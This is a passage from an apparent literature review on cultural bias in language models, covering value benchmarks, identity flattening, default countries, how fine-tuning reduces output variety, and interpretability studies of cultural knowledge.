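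The replies can be compared with one another without using the survey figures. When an English prompt named the country, the average score ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany, so the models did adapt their advice. Only India's average was close to the neutral score of 3. A third of the Nigerian prompts were in English and named no country, so they were identical to the American ones. Replies to these prompts scored 4.17, and naming Nigeria lowered the score to about 3.8. The judges knew each user's supposed country, which could have influenced their scores. But they scored replies to the identical American prompts at 4.23, so the influence was probably small.

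Even if the benchmark were correct, a reply that matched it would not necessarily be good advice. In the dilemma about a wife's career, the user writes that she does not want to give up her job. A reply that takes her side counts as individualist, but the average opinion in her country does little to predict whether she would find it helpful. The audit also used only ten dilemmas, translated by machine, and no one from the countries concerned rated the replies. It is therefore reasonable evidence that naming a country changes a chatbot's advice, but poor evidence of how far that advice is from local values.

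### Variety within a group

National averages also hide disagreement within a country. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, looked for this variety in written answers. They asked 3,200 people from 16 groups in the United States, defined by race, gender, age or disability, about topics such as immigration and what life is like for someone in their group. They then told four models from 2023 to answer as a member of each group, and collected 100 replies to each question.

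The models' replies varied less than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. On a five-point scale, 100 replies from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the points. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while human participants described a range of pronouns and some disagreement about who counts as non-binary. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not restore the human variety, and GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its replies became as varied in meaning as people's.

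Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that the prediction objective erases less likely answers by rewarding the likelier one. But as the wedding example showed, the penalty is smallest when a model keeps the true proportions. Their experiment can't determine whether the objective is responsible, because all four models had been through some post-training. The prompts may also have contributed to the sameness, since human participants could draw on their whole lives while the model received only a label such as "woman". In a separate test without human answers for comparison, three of the four models gave a wider range of replies when given short biographies instead of demographic labels. More detail may not be enough, however, since the simulated survey respondents described earlier had detailed profiles and still varied too little.

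Having plenty of text about a place does not guarantee varied answers either. In the travel advice that Qadri and colleagues collected, every recommendation for Northern Europe was London and 94 percent of those for Western Europe were Paris, though each city holds less than a tenth of its region's population. Northern Africa appeared in only about 8 of the 280 replies, but those named five different cities. Recommending the most famous city is reasonable for one traveler, but variety is lost when thousands of travelers get the same reply.

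The replies in Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's study also sounded as if outsiders had written them. One model, speaking as a person with impaired vision, began its answer about immigration by saying that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". For several groups, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the replies were often closer to what outsiders wrote when imitating the group than to what members wrote about themselves. The researchers think this is because a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people and rarely in text they write themselves. If so, training on more text about a group could make a model better at reproducing the outsider's view. Consistent with this explanation, replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought replies closer to what Black men wrote, perhaps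 because authors' names often accompany their writing online.

### Reading too much into a name

A user's name can also skew a model's answers. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) opened conversations with "My name is" and one of 900 popular first names from 30 countries, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model classified whether each reply leaned toward a particular culture, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 95 percent of a sample.

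Names changed the replies even though nobody had asked for culturally tailored advice. On average, about 7 percent of clothing replies leaned toward the culture being checked without a name, and about 12 percent did with a name from that culture. With Korean or Russian names, the share of one Llama model's replies that leaned toward the matching country rose by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect or made suggestions from those countries rarer.

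Many names are used in several countries, and the models usually favored one of them. Replies to Ali leaned toward Turkey 7.3 percent of the time, Iran 4.7 percent, Morocco 3.5 percent and Egypt 2.2 percent. Replies to Mark leaned toward the United States ten times as often as toward Canada. Pawar and colleagues see this as flattening, but some of these leanings may be fair guesses. The United States has more than eight times as many people as Canada, so a model given only the name Mark should favor it. Population cannot explain the replies to Ali, because Egypt has more people than Turkey, though the name may be more common in Turkey.

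When the prompt included no name, the most frequent cultural references were Japanese and Indian. The judge checked for cultural content and may well have counted a suggestion of jeans or a sandwich as having none, so this result may not contradict the evidence of an American default.

The same model can read too much into a user's name and ignore a French shop receipt. A name such as Jun appears in a lot of text about Japanese customs, so it makes Japanese suggestions more likely whether or not the user wants them. The name of a French retailer may not affect the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit in the same way. A name is also a weak guide to what a user wants, since someone called Jun may have lived in Toronto all his life and want a recipe for chili. Pawar and colleagues recommend that models state their assumptions so that users can correct them. Their experiments used only English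 and mostly small models, and they did not ask people with these names which replies they preferred.

### How far to trust the tests

Besides the use of nations as cultures and of a few annotators as spokespeople for a whole group, AlKhamissi and colleagues found four recurring problems in the benchmarks they reviewed:

- The data come from platforms whose users are mostly Western, urban and digitally literate.
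- Survey scales replace moral reasoning.
- Majority answers count as correct even where people disagree.
- Questions leave out the situation that gives a behavior its meaning.

The everyday-norms study avoids some of these problems. It asked residents of each society directly, and a typical average rests on 54 ratings rather than two or three annotators. It also specifies a situation for every behavior, although a rating for kissing in a public park still doesn't record who is kissing whom. The study still treats countries as units, and its samples were not nationally representative, with students making up about 70 percent of respondents. If the students were unusual, a model could be marked wrong for describing the rest of the country correctly. The researchers checked this by asking GPT-5 specifically about university students, but its correlation with the students' ratings rose only from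 0.28 to 0.30. National averages from the same survey also correlated fairly well (0.73 to 0.85) with representative surveys on questions about religion, gender and freedom of choice.

Models' answers can also change with the wording of a question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind survey-based tests and found significant limitations in the approach. The assumptions are that results stay stable when the format changes, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. The second matters most for the map of values, which reduces each country to ten questions. Compression has been more consistent across formats. Eriksson and colleagues asked their questions in three ways, including on a scale from 0 to 100, and the spread ratio stayed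 between 0.39 and 0.55 for every model.

Random variation in a model's answers adds to their spread, which can hide compression. On a subset of 26 societies, GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.53 when the researchers averaged five answers to each question, but about 0.64 when they averaged two. Asking each question only once would therefore make an erratic model look more sensitive to culture than a steady one.

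Comparing only average answers can also hide errors. If half the people in a country rate a behavior at 2 and the other half at −2, a model that estimates 0 gets a perfect score for that country, though nobody there holds that view. Tests that compare whole distributions of answers can detect this error. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) makes this kind of comparison using the World Values Survey.

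## Models compared before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with the chatbot that developers built from it can help show which stage of training flattened the chatbot's answers, which tests of the chatbot alone can't do. Both versions learned from the same web text, so if they answer differently, the most likely cause is post-training.

### Which country a chatbot picks

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of this kind for culture. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to draft 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from mythology to labor markets, and removed any that hinted at a location. A typical question asks what values shape family life "in region/place", with instructions to answer briefly and choose the place. They put the questions to eight deployed models in 24 languages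 and collected about 253,000 answers. Another model listed up to five countries mentioned in each answer, and its lists were correct for 98 percent of a hand-checked sample of 264.

Most answers were set in a country where the language of the prompt is official. The share ranged from 43 percent for Cohere's Command R to 78 percent for GPT-4o mini. Such a country is a sensible guess when the user gives no other clue. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that models also use language as a proxy for legal jurisdiction.

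Within a language, though, one country often accounted for most of the answers. France accounted for about 78 percent of the French answers set in a country where French is official. Brazil accounted for about 80 percent of the equivalent Portuguese answers, close to its 74 percent share of the cultural web text in that language. The answer shares are approximate because an answer can mention several countries.

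Apart from countries where the prompt's language is official, the eight models named Japan most often, about 13,300 times, followed by the United States at about 9,500. They named India and China about 3,900 times each. Japan led in five models, the United States led in GPT-4o mini and Command R, and the two tied in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan led in 11, including Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the United States led in the other 11, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Even in English, the models named Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times. Greece was prominent in answers about beliefs, and France in answers about history.

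A model can name Japan without expressing Japanese values. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' values with those of several countries, using prompts that named no culture, and found that the United States was the closest match overall. A chatbot might therefore use Japan as its example of family life and still give American-sounding advice about a user's own family. The instruction to pick a place may also encourage models to choose a distinctive example, whereas an ordinary user who asks about family values may get a list that mentions no country.

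People might favor some of the same countries, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't survey people. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports a smaller comparison, in which people and six models each picked a successful country and wrote about it. People chose an Asian country 47 percent of the time, compared with 57 to 100 percent for the models. About 8 percent of people chose an African country, but only one of the models ever did. The models thus favored Asian countries more strongly than people did, at least on a question about success.

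### Languages with more web text

Models named more countries in languages with more web text. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared the number of different countries models named in each language with that language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training corpora draw on. The rank correlation was 0.84, but the ordinary correlation, which also reflects the size of the differences, was only 0.50. Models named an average of 157 countries in English, which makes up 45 percent of the archive, and 38 in Amharic, which makes up 0.003 percent.

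This correlation is the study's best evidence that pretraining data matters. If the relationship is causal, collecting more text in small languages would widen the range of places that models mention in them. However, languages with more web text probably also have more fine-tuning examples, so the correlation could come from either pretraining or fine-tuning. Languages with similar amounts of text can also give very different results. Hindi and Catalan each make up just under 0.2 percent of Common Crawl, but models named 56 countries in Hindi and 121 in Catalan.

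A longer list of countries isn't always better. About 77 percent of the Amharic answers were set in a country where Amharic is official, which probably suits most people who write in Amharic but leaves fewer answers in which other countries could appear. Judged by the number of countries, a model that ignored the language of the question and picked countries at random would look more diverse than one that made a good guess about the user.

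### From base model to chatbot

To find out when these preferences arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models with their finished versions, using the English questions. They measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries with normalized entropy. A common version is

$$H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of mentions that go to country $i$ and $n$ is the number of countries named. The score is 1 when every country gets the same share and approaches 0 when one country gets nearly everything.

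Suppose a base model names four countries 25 times each. Its normalized entropy is 1. After fine-tuning, it names Japan 82 times and nine other countries twice each. It now names ten countries instead of four, but its normalized entropy falls to 0.38. A country named twice adds as much to the count of countries as one named 82 times, so the count can rise while the answers become more concentrated.

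Entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs, and the average fell from 0.73 to 0.65. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.71. The larger Gemma model's entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.73, but the number of countries it named rose from 80 to 154. Because $n$ is in the denominator, naming more countries lowers the score by itself, so this model's answers may not have become more concentrated.

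Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in only four pairs, though the average went from 299 to 343. The base models also left far more questions without a usable answer (243 on average, against 13 for the finished models), and among usable answers, the United States was about as common before post-training as after it. Post-training didn't push every company's models toward the same countries. Mentions of China fell in the five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models but rose in all three Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes. In the smallest Qwen model, they rose from 32 to 310.

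The OLMo models help to locate the change because their developers release versions from the intermediate stages too.

| Model and stage | Countries named | Entropy | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 102 | 0.84 | 64 | 97 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 151 | 0.63 | 130 | 520 |
| finished | 158 | 0.64 | 163 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B, base | 88 | 0.77 | 61 | 216 |
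| after supervised fine-tuning | 151 | 0.65 | 361 | 390 |
| finished | 161 | 0.71 | 221 | 368 |
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 114 | 0.74 | 35 | 186 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 145 | 0.66 | 395 | 212 |
| finished | 124 | 0.64 | 478 | 171 |

Entropy changed most during supervised fine-tuning each time. In OLMo-2-7B, it fell from the equivalent of about 49 equally common countries to about 24. Later training had smaller effects, though it restored half of the lost entropy in OLMo-2-32B.

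The base models and chatbots received different prompts, which weakens the comparison. A base model only continues text, so the researchers gave it four worked examples, two of which answered a question about religion in a chosen country. They discarded answers that used either of those countries. The Olmo-3 base model still gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. As a check, the researchers gave the base models' prompt to three finished OLMo models. The smaller models' answers changed more than the largest one's, but Japan and the United States stayed prominent in all three, so the prompts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

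The comparison also covers only English, and its models all date from 2024 or 2025. Nobody has shown that supervised fine-tuning has the same effect on answers in Hausa or Amharic, or on the strongest current models.

### What fine-tuning examples can change

The large shift during supervised fine-tuning suggests that the examples used in that stage are responsible. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) provide controlled evidence that such examples can change a model's opinions. They fine-tuned the same base models on one of two public datasets, then asked 550 questions about contested topics. One Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, but more supportive of it when trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Most of the change came early in training.

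Preference training on standard data then made little difference, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which those answers expressed different values, preference training could change the model's position. The small effect of later stages may therefore be due to the data developers usually choose.

It is harder to say what in the examples would favor Japan. The available counts don't suggest that they mention Japan most often. In the cultural prompts that Sahu and colleagues tagged in Dolci Instruct, part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, India appeared more often than any other country. Yet fine-tuning raised Olmo-3-7B's mentions of Japan from 35 to 395 and those of India only from 43 to 97. The tags don't cover the answers, though. Older models wrote many of those answers and may have passed on a habit of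 using Japan as an example. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues recommend examining the instructions but did not do so themselves.

Fine-tuning might also bring out a preference that the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the test topics. The resulting model still favored one image for four of the five topics. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't adopt the comparison and still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the example for the model to adopt the sandwich comparison.

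The narrowing can also occur without fine-tuning. When given only "time is" to complete, the base model produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came first, as it might in a chatbot's reply, 87 percent of the completions compared time to a river.

If preferences for countries work in the same way, the web text could contain a preference for Japan that appears only once a model answers as an assistant. Two findings suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Worked examples were enough to narrow the base models' metaphors, but the base models in the country study also had worked examples and still spread their answers fairly evenly. Fortier and colleagues also found that the image a base model used most often wasn't always the one the finished model used most often. Most likely, pretraining supplies several strong candidates and fine-tuning influences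 which one becomes the most common answer.

A few cultural examples scattered through a large fine-tuning set may have no effect if they conflict with answers that are already likely under the model, though repeating them a modest number of times might be enough to change its output. Adding web text alone may broaden the range of possible answers without changing which one is most likely.

### A general loss of variety

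Chatbots' answers are also repetitive on questions unrelated to places. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each, and measured the similarity of the answers with embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The study tested only finished models and did not establish what causes the repetition.

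These scores make the answers look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answered the same request. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But people have long used the metaphor "time is a river" too, and without their answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how much of the similarity is peculiar to models.

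*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for a single word, which avoids the problem with embeddings. It covers 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 96 prompts such as "Name a tree," for which 95 percent of the answers were "oak." Earlier research had recorded people's answers for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. In models with public intermediate versions, the largest shift toward the common answer again came during supervised fine-tuning.

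How often a word appears in text explains little of this. Among the words the models gave, the one they gave most often was also the most common in text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but 92 percent of the 828 vegetable answers were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato". This makes it less likely that adding text about a country would be enough to make that country a model's default.

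Later stages of training can make different models' answers even more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two families of models through post-training. The average distance between different models' answers was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. The researchers didn't compare these distances with those for the base models, which needed different prompts. The trend over time depended on how they measured it. Between 2024 and 2026, the distance between different models' answers fell by 10 percent when they compared whole answers, but rose by nearly 10 percent when they compared them sentence by sentence.

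The choice of examples affects how much variety a model loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared two versions of Olmo 3. In the first, supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions written by two other models removed 62 percent of the base model's variety in meaning. On questions from PRISM, which include contested values, this version ended up with 78 percent less variety than the base model. The second version started from the first one's fine-tuned model and learned from a broader set of examples, which reduced the loss to 38 percent. Preference training then removed more, and the two versions finished with similar variety. Versions trained only on rewards, without supervised fine-tuning or preference training, kept 93 percent. Some loss is desirable, because part of a base model's variety consists of mistakes.

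*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes research in which post-training made separate answers more alike but put more perspectives into each one. The usual measures of variety compare separate answers, so a chatbot that explained the same three wedding customs in every reply would score poorly, though it might serve users better than one that picked a custom at random.

### How much general narrowing explains

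A general loss of variety could account for much of the concentration on a few countries, since a model that gives its most common answer more often to every kind of question will also do so for questions about places. But the effect may be milder for countries than for trees or tools. In Parikh's census, the most common country made up only 31 percent of the answers, one of the lowest figures among the 96 categories.

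It is less clear that general narrowing explains which countries benefit. In the formula for preference training, sharpening makes the leading answer to a question more dominant without changing the order of equally useful answers. In the country study, the leading country changed in four of the eight pairs, each time to Japan. But the totals combine 1,320 different questions, and sharpening the answers to each question separately can change which country leads overall. Suppose a base model always names the United States on two questions, and on eight others names Japan 30 percent of the time, the United States 20 percent, and various other countries the rest of the time. The United States leads overall, with 36 percent to Japan's 24. If the model then always gives its most common answer to each question, Japan leads by 80 percent to 20. Repeating each question many times before and after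 fine-tuning would show whether this happened. The tenfold rise of China in the smallest Qwen model is harder to explain this way and suggests that the company's choice of data also mattered.

A model's default answers can become less varied without the model becoming less responsive to a culture named in the prompt. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of four models and concluded that instruction tuning strengthens the base models' existing tendency to distinguish between cultures. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh a culture's norms against a person's own preferences. After post-training, Llama gave more weight to personal preferences, while Mistral and DeepSeek followed cultural norms more closely.

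Even fine-tuning on cultural data can make a model's answers differ less between countries. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as particular people, such as a female teacher in China. The models' agreement with the real respondents improved by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. They also scored how much the answers differed between characters from different countries. The six models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and all scored below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for real people.

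Some of this drop is expected. The figure for real people includes disagreements between individuals as well as between countries, and a model that can't predict an individual's answer does best by giving a common one. But the figure for one version of Gemma 2 fell from 17.5 to 0.5, which leaves almost no room for national differences. The model's agreement with the survey respondents rose by about two points, so a developer who checked only that score would have considered the training a success.

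## Studies of model internals: missing knowledge or unused knowledge

When a chatbot gives an American answer to a question asked in Bengali, the model may never have learned the local answer, or it may have learned it but not used it. More text from or about Bangladesh could supply a missing answer, but a clearer prompt or different post-training might help more if the model already knows it. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning can't easily separate these explanations, because it relies on what the models write. Researchers have also tried making the question easier, to see whether the model then gives the local answer, and examining the calculations inside the model.

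### Naming the country

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. The paper calls this difference between explicit prompts, which state the country, and implicit prompts, which hint at it only through the language, the explicit–implicit localization gap.

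The questions used to measure the gap offered two answers, one American and one from a country where people speak Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali. Some asked for a likely first name or city, and others were about customs and everyday culture. The explicit prompts were in English and began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey." The implicit prompts were in the local language, without that sentence. Most of the seven models scored more than 10 percentage points higher with explicit prompts, and Aya-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, scored 68 points higher in Bengali. When the prompt gave no cultural context, GPT-4o often declined to guess, which is arguably the right response. It refused 64 percent of the questions about cities.

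Putting a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly shrank the gap in every model and language. A model that only has to choose between George and Sergey doesn't need to work out for itself that the country matters. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the finding that chatbots infer a user's country from clues and still don't adapt their answers.

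The two-option format may also overstate the models' knowledge. Because the alternative is always American, a model that had learned only that George is not a Turkish name would score as well as one that had learned common Turkish names. When the country was named, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 86 to 91 percent of the time for the four non-English languages. When it was not, the model did so 55 to 62 percent of the time, little better than chance.

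A small gap in accuracy between prompts that name the country and prompts that don't may just mean that the model knows little. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) tested the smaller Gemma 2 2B on countries that share a language. The model's accuracy on questions about Morocco was 12.6 percent whether or not the prompt named the country.

### Changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts and copy the state at one layer from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the copied state carried information that affects the answer.

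Veselovsky and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on a question in Russian, with options labeled A and B, and copied the model's internal states into a run on the same question in English, with options labeled 1 and 2. Copying the states at roughly layers 23 to 30 made the model much more likely to choose the Russian name in the English run, and it still answered with a number rather than a letter. The copied states therefore carried the cultural context rather than a finished answer. The same layers mattered when the context came from a sentence naming the country, and the effect was stronger.

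Steering uses this kind of information to change a model's behavior. The researchers average the states for prompts that name a country, subtract the average for the same prompts without it, and add the difference to the model's state as it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar{h}_{\text{country}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no country}})$$

Here $h$ is the original state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The difference in brackets is called a steering vector. The table gives the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local.

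| Country | No country named | Steered with the average vector for other countries | Steered with the country's own vector | Country named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

Vectors made only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent. Names carry little information about cities, so the model must already have learned which cities belong to which country. The average vector for other countries also helped, which suggests that part of the effect is a general push away from American answers. Veselovsky and colleagues checked this with questions whose options came from several cultures and saw a similar improvement.

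Naming the country reduces variety. The researchers had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories and measured how alike the versions were. For Gemma 2 9B in Russian, the average similarity was 0.27 with no country named, 0.31 with the country named and 0.28 with steering. In the version published in 2026, Veselovsky and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between local accuracy and variety. Steering doesn't clearly avoid the trade-off, because steered models kept more variety but chose the local answer less often than when the country was named. A model acting as judge rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those written with the country named, but no readers from those countries rated them.

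Steering is also hard to use as a remedy. It requires access to a model's internal states, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have, and someone has to decide which country's vector to add.

### Recognizing a god and naming one

Folklorists have cataloged roles, such as the sun god, that recur in many mythological traditions, so researchers can ask the same question about each tradition. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters on 27 roles in ten traditions, including Greek, Norse, Finnish and Mesopotamian.

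| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A classifier identifies a figure's tradition from the model's internal state | 79% |
| The model picks the right name from ten that fill the same role | 67% |
| The model supplies the name itself | 26% |

The classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal states to predict something about the text. The researchers gave each model sentences like "Ra embodies the role of the sun god", which never mentioned the tradition. They fitted the probe to most of the names and tested it on the rest. In about 65 percent of cases, the probe identified the tradition but the model failed to supply the name. In about 18 percent, both failed.

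Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the differences between cultures well but lose them when they produce an answer, and that training on more text from neglected cultures would therefore address only the smaller problem. Their results don't fully support this. The probe only had to identify which tradition a name came from, while the model had to produce the name. Somebody who can tell that Väinämöinen is Finnish can't necessarily recall who plays a given role in Finnish myth. The tradition can also often be guessed from the spelling. A classifier that used only the letters of the names was right about 60 percent of the time, so the models' internal states added roughly 19 points.

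Picking a name from ten is a better test of knowledge, but spelling could help there too, since a model asked about Finnish mythology can look for the name that seems Finnish. Even a model that does know the name, but only weakly, might recognize it without being able to recall it. More text about Finnish myths could help the model recall the name, so a correct multiple-choice answer doesn't imply that more data would be useless.

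The researchers used the logit lens to see when the answer forms. This technique takes the model's last step, which turns the final state into word probabilities, and applies it to the states of earlier layers. The right names began to appear as the most likely continuation only in the last 12 percent of layers, usually after the layer where the probe worked best. Activation patching also had its largest effect near the end. These results are good evidence that models distinguish the traditions before they select a name. They are weaker evidence that a model had the right name available internally but failed to output it, partly because the logit lens can miss information in earlier layers.

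When the models failed on unfamiliar gods, they tended to refuse, reply vaguely or name another figure from the right tradition rather than substitute a Greek god. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time. The clearest substitution was in the multiple-choice test, where 49 percent of the errors about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart. That share may be a little high, because the answer key gives Prometheus as both the Greek and the Roman thief of fire.

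The answer key may also have lowered the score for supplying names. It describes one role as the thunder god's weapon but gives Zeus as the Greek answer, so a model that said "thunderbolt" would presumably get no credit. Models almost never gave the expected answer for roles with no obvious name, such as "tabu against looking". Knowing a country's gods is also a narrow skill, and may be a poor guide to whether a model knows how people there arrange a wedding.

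### When little bias means little knowledge

In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) looked for flattening in what a model associates with each culture. Using their method, CultureScope, they ask a model a question, such as where Greeks like to vacation within Greece. They then copy the model's internal state behind the answer into a second prompt, which makes the model list related things. For this question, the lists included Santorini and Crete but also Istanbul.

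They then calculated how much of what is distinctive about one culture also turns up for another. If item $k$ appears $g_{k,y}$ times for culture $y$, and $E_{k,y}$ is the number expected if items were spread evenly, its distinctiveness is

$$\chi_{k,y} = \frac{\left(\max(0,\; g_{k,y} - E_{k,y})\right)^2}{E_{k,y}}$$

The flattening score from culture $y$ to culture $z$ is the sum of $\chi_{k,y}$ over all items that are also distinctive of $z$. Suppose the method produces 100 items each for China, South Korea and Spain, and one dish appears 12 times for China, 9 times for South Korea and never for Spain. The expected count for each country is 7, so the dish adds 25/7, or about 3.6, to the score from China to South Korea but only about 0.6 to the score from South Korea to China. A dish that appeared equally often for all three would add nothing.

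In Llama 3.1 8B, the links were often strongest between neighbors, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Places the method recovered little about, such as Assam and Ethiopia, had weak links. Yu and colleagues think this is because the model knows little about these places, not because it treats them more fairly. The score also contributes to the pattern because it is a total rather than a share. A culture with few recovered items will tend to score low even if a large proportion of them overlap with another culture's.

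A multiple-choice test gives some independent support. Its wrong options were the right answers for other countries, which makes guessing by elimination harder than in a choice between George and Sergey. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were right only 35 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For Greece, Indonesia and South Korea, all three chose a neighboring country's answer 4 or 5 percentage points more often than another wrong answer. For Assam, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and northern Nigeria, two of the three showed no such preference, and accuracy was lower in all of them, as one would expect if the models were guessing. However, the preference for answers from countries with widely documented languages was small everywhere and no weaker for the low-resource group.

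The same study found signs of unused knowledge. When Yu and colleagues prefixed the original question with the items CultureScope had extracted, Llama 3.1's accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge rose from 48 to 55 percent. The other two models gained 2 and 4 points. The items came from the model's own internal state, so the researchers added no outside facts.

### Features for particular cultures

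A single number in a model's internal state usually helps represent many unrelated things, which makes the state hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few "features" from a list of many thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature for olives and olive oil that Mediterranean countries shared, and others for individual countries' cuisines and institutions.

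The researchers selected the features that best distinguished 4,334 statements about 22 countries and averaged them into a profile for each country. When prompts named no country, 33 percent of responses were closest to the United States profile and 27 percent to the United Kingdom profile. The list of countries somewhat favored this result, because it included seven mainly English-speaking entries, with England and Scotland counted separately from the United Kingdom, and no country in South America or sub-Saharan Africa.

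They also used the profiles to steer open-ended creative writing. Two judge models compared steered texts from Gemma 2 9B with unsteered texts from prompts that named the country. For faithfulness to the culture, the judges preferred the steered text in 48 percent of comparisons and the unsteered text in 24 percent. For the rarity of cultural references, they preferred the steered text in 53 percent and the unsteered text in 17 percent. A steering vector can push a model toward Turkish subjects, but it can hardly contain the details of a particular dish or festival, so most of those details must come from what the model learned in training. The results suggest that models know more about these countries than they use when a prompt names the country. The benefit varied between countries, and Khanuja and colleagues note that this leaves room for real gaps in knowledge.

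*YaPO*, which learns its steering vectors from preferred and rejected answers, shows how much the gains from steering can differ between places. For prompts that named the country, steering Gemma 2 2B raised its accuracy from 34 to 53 percent for Portugal and from 22 to 37 percent for Mozambique. Accuracy rose only from 12.6 to 14.0 percent for Morocco and from 15.0 to 16.9 percent for the Levant. If the model had known much about Morocco, steering should probably have brought more of it out. But the small gain doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, because another method might find it. Mozambique's improvement also suggests that a country's total amount of web text isn't the only thing that matters, and the model's weak Arabic may partly explain the low scores for Morocco and the Levant. Bounhar and colleagues used another model, Gemini, to write the answers, so the test itself may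 be somewhat flattened.

A probe or feature can pick up information that is present in a model but has little influence on what it writes. In *The Culture Within*, features predicted how models would respond to cultural prompts much better than they controlled the responses. Switching off parts of a model gives more direct evidence of their influence. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto et al., 2026) reports that suppressing certain neurons lowered performance on cultural tests by up to 30 percent but left performance on general language tests largely unaffected. Neurons tied to one culture also supported knowledge of related cultures, which is consistent with the overlap CultureScope found between neighboring cultures.

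### English or the local language

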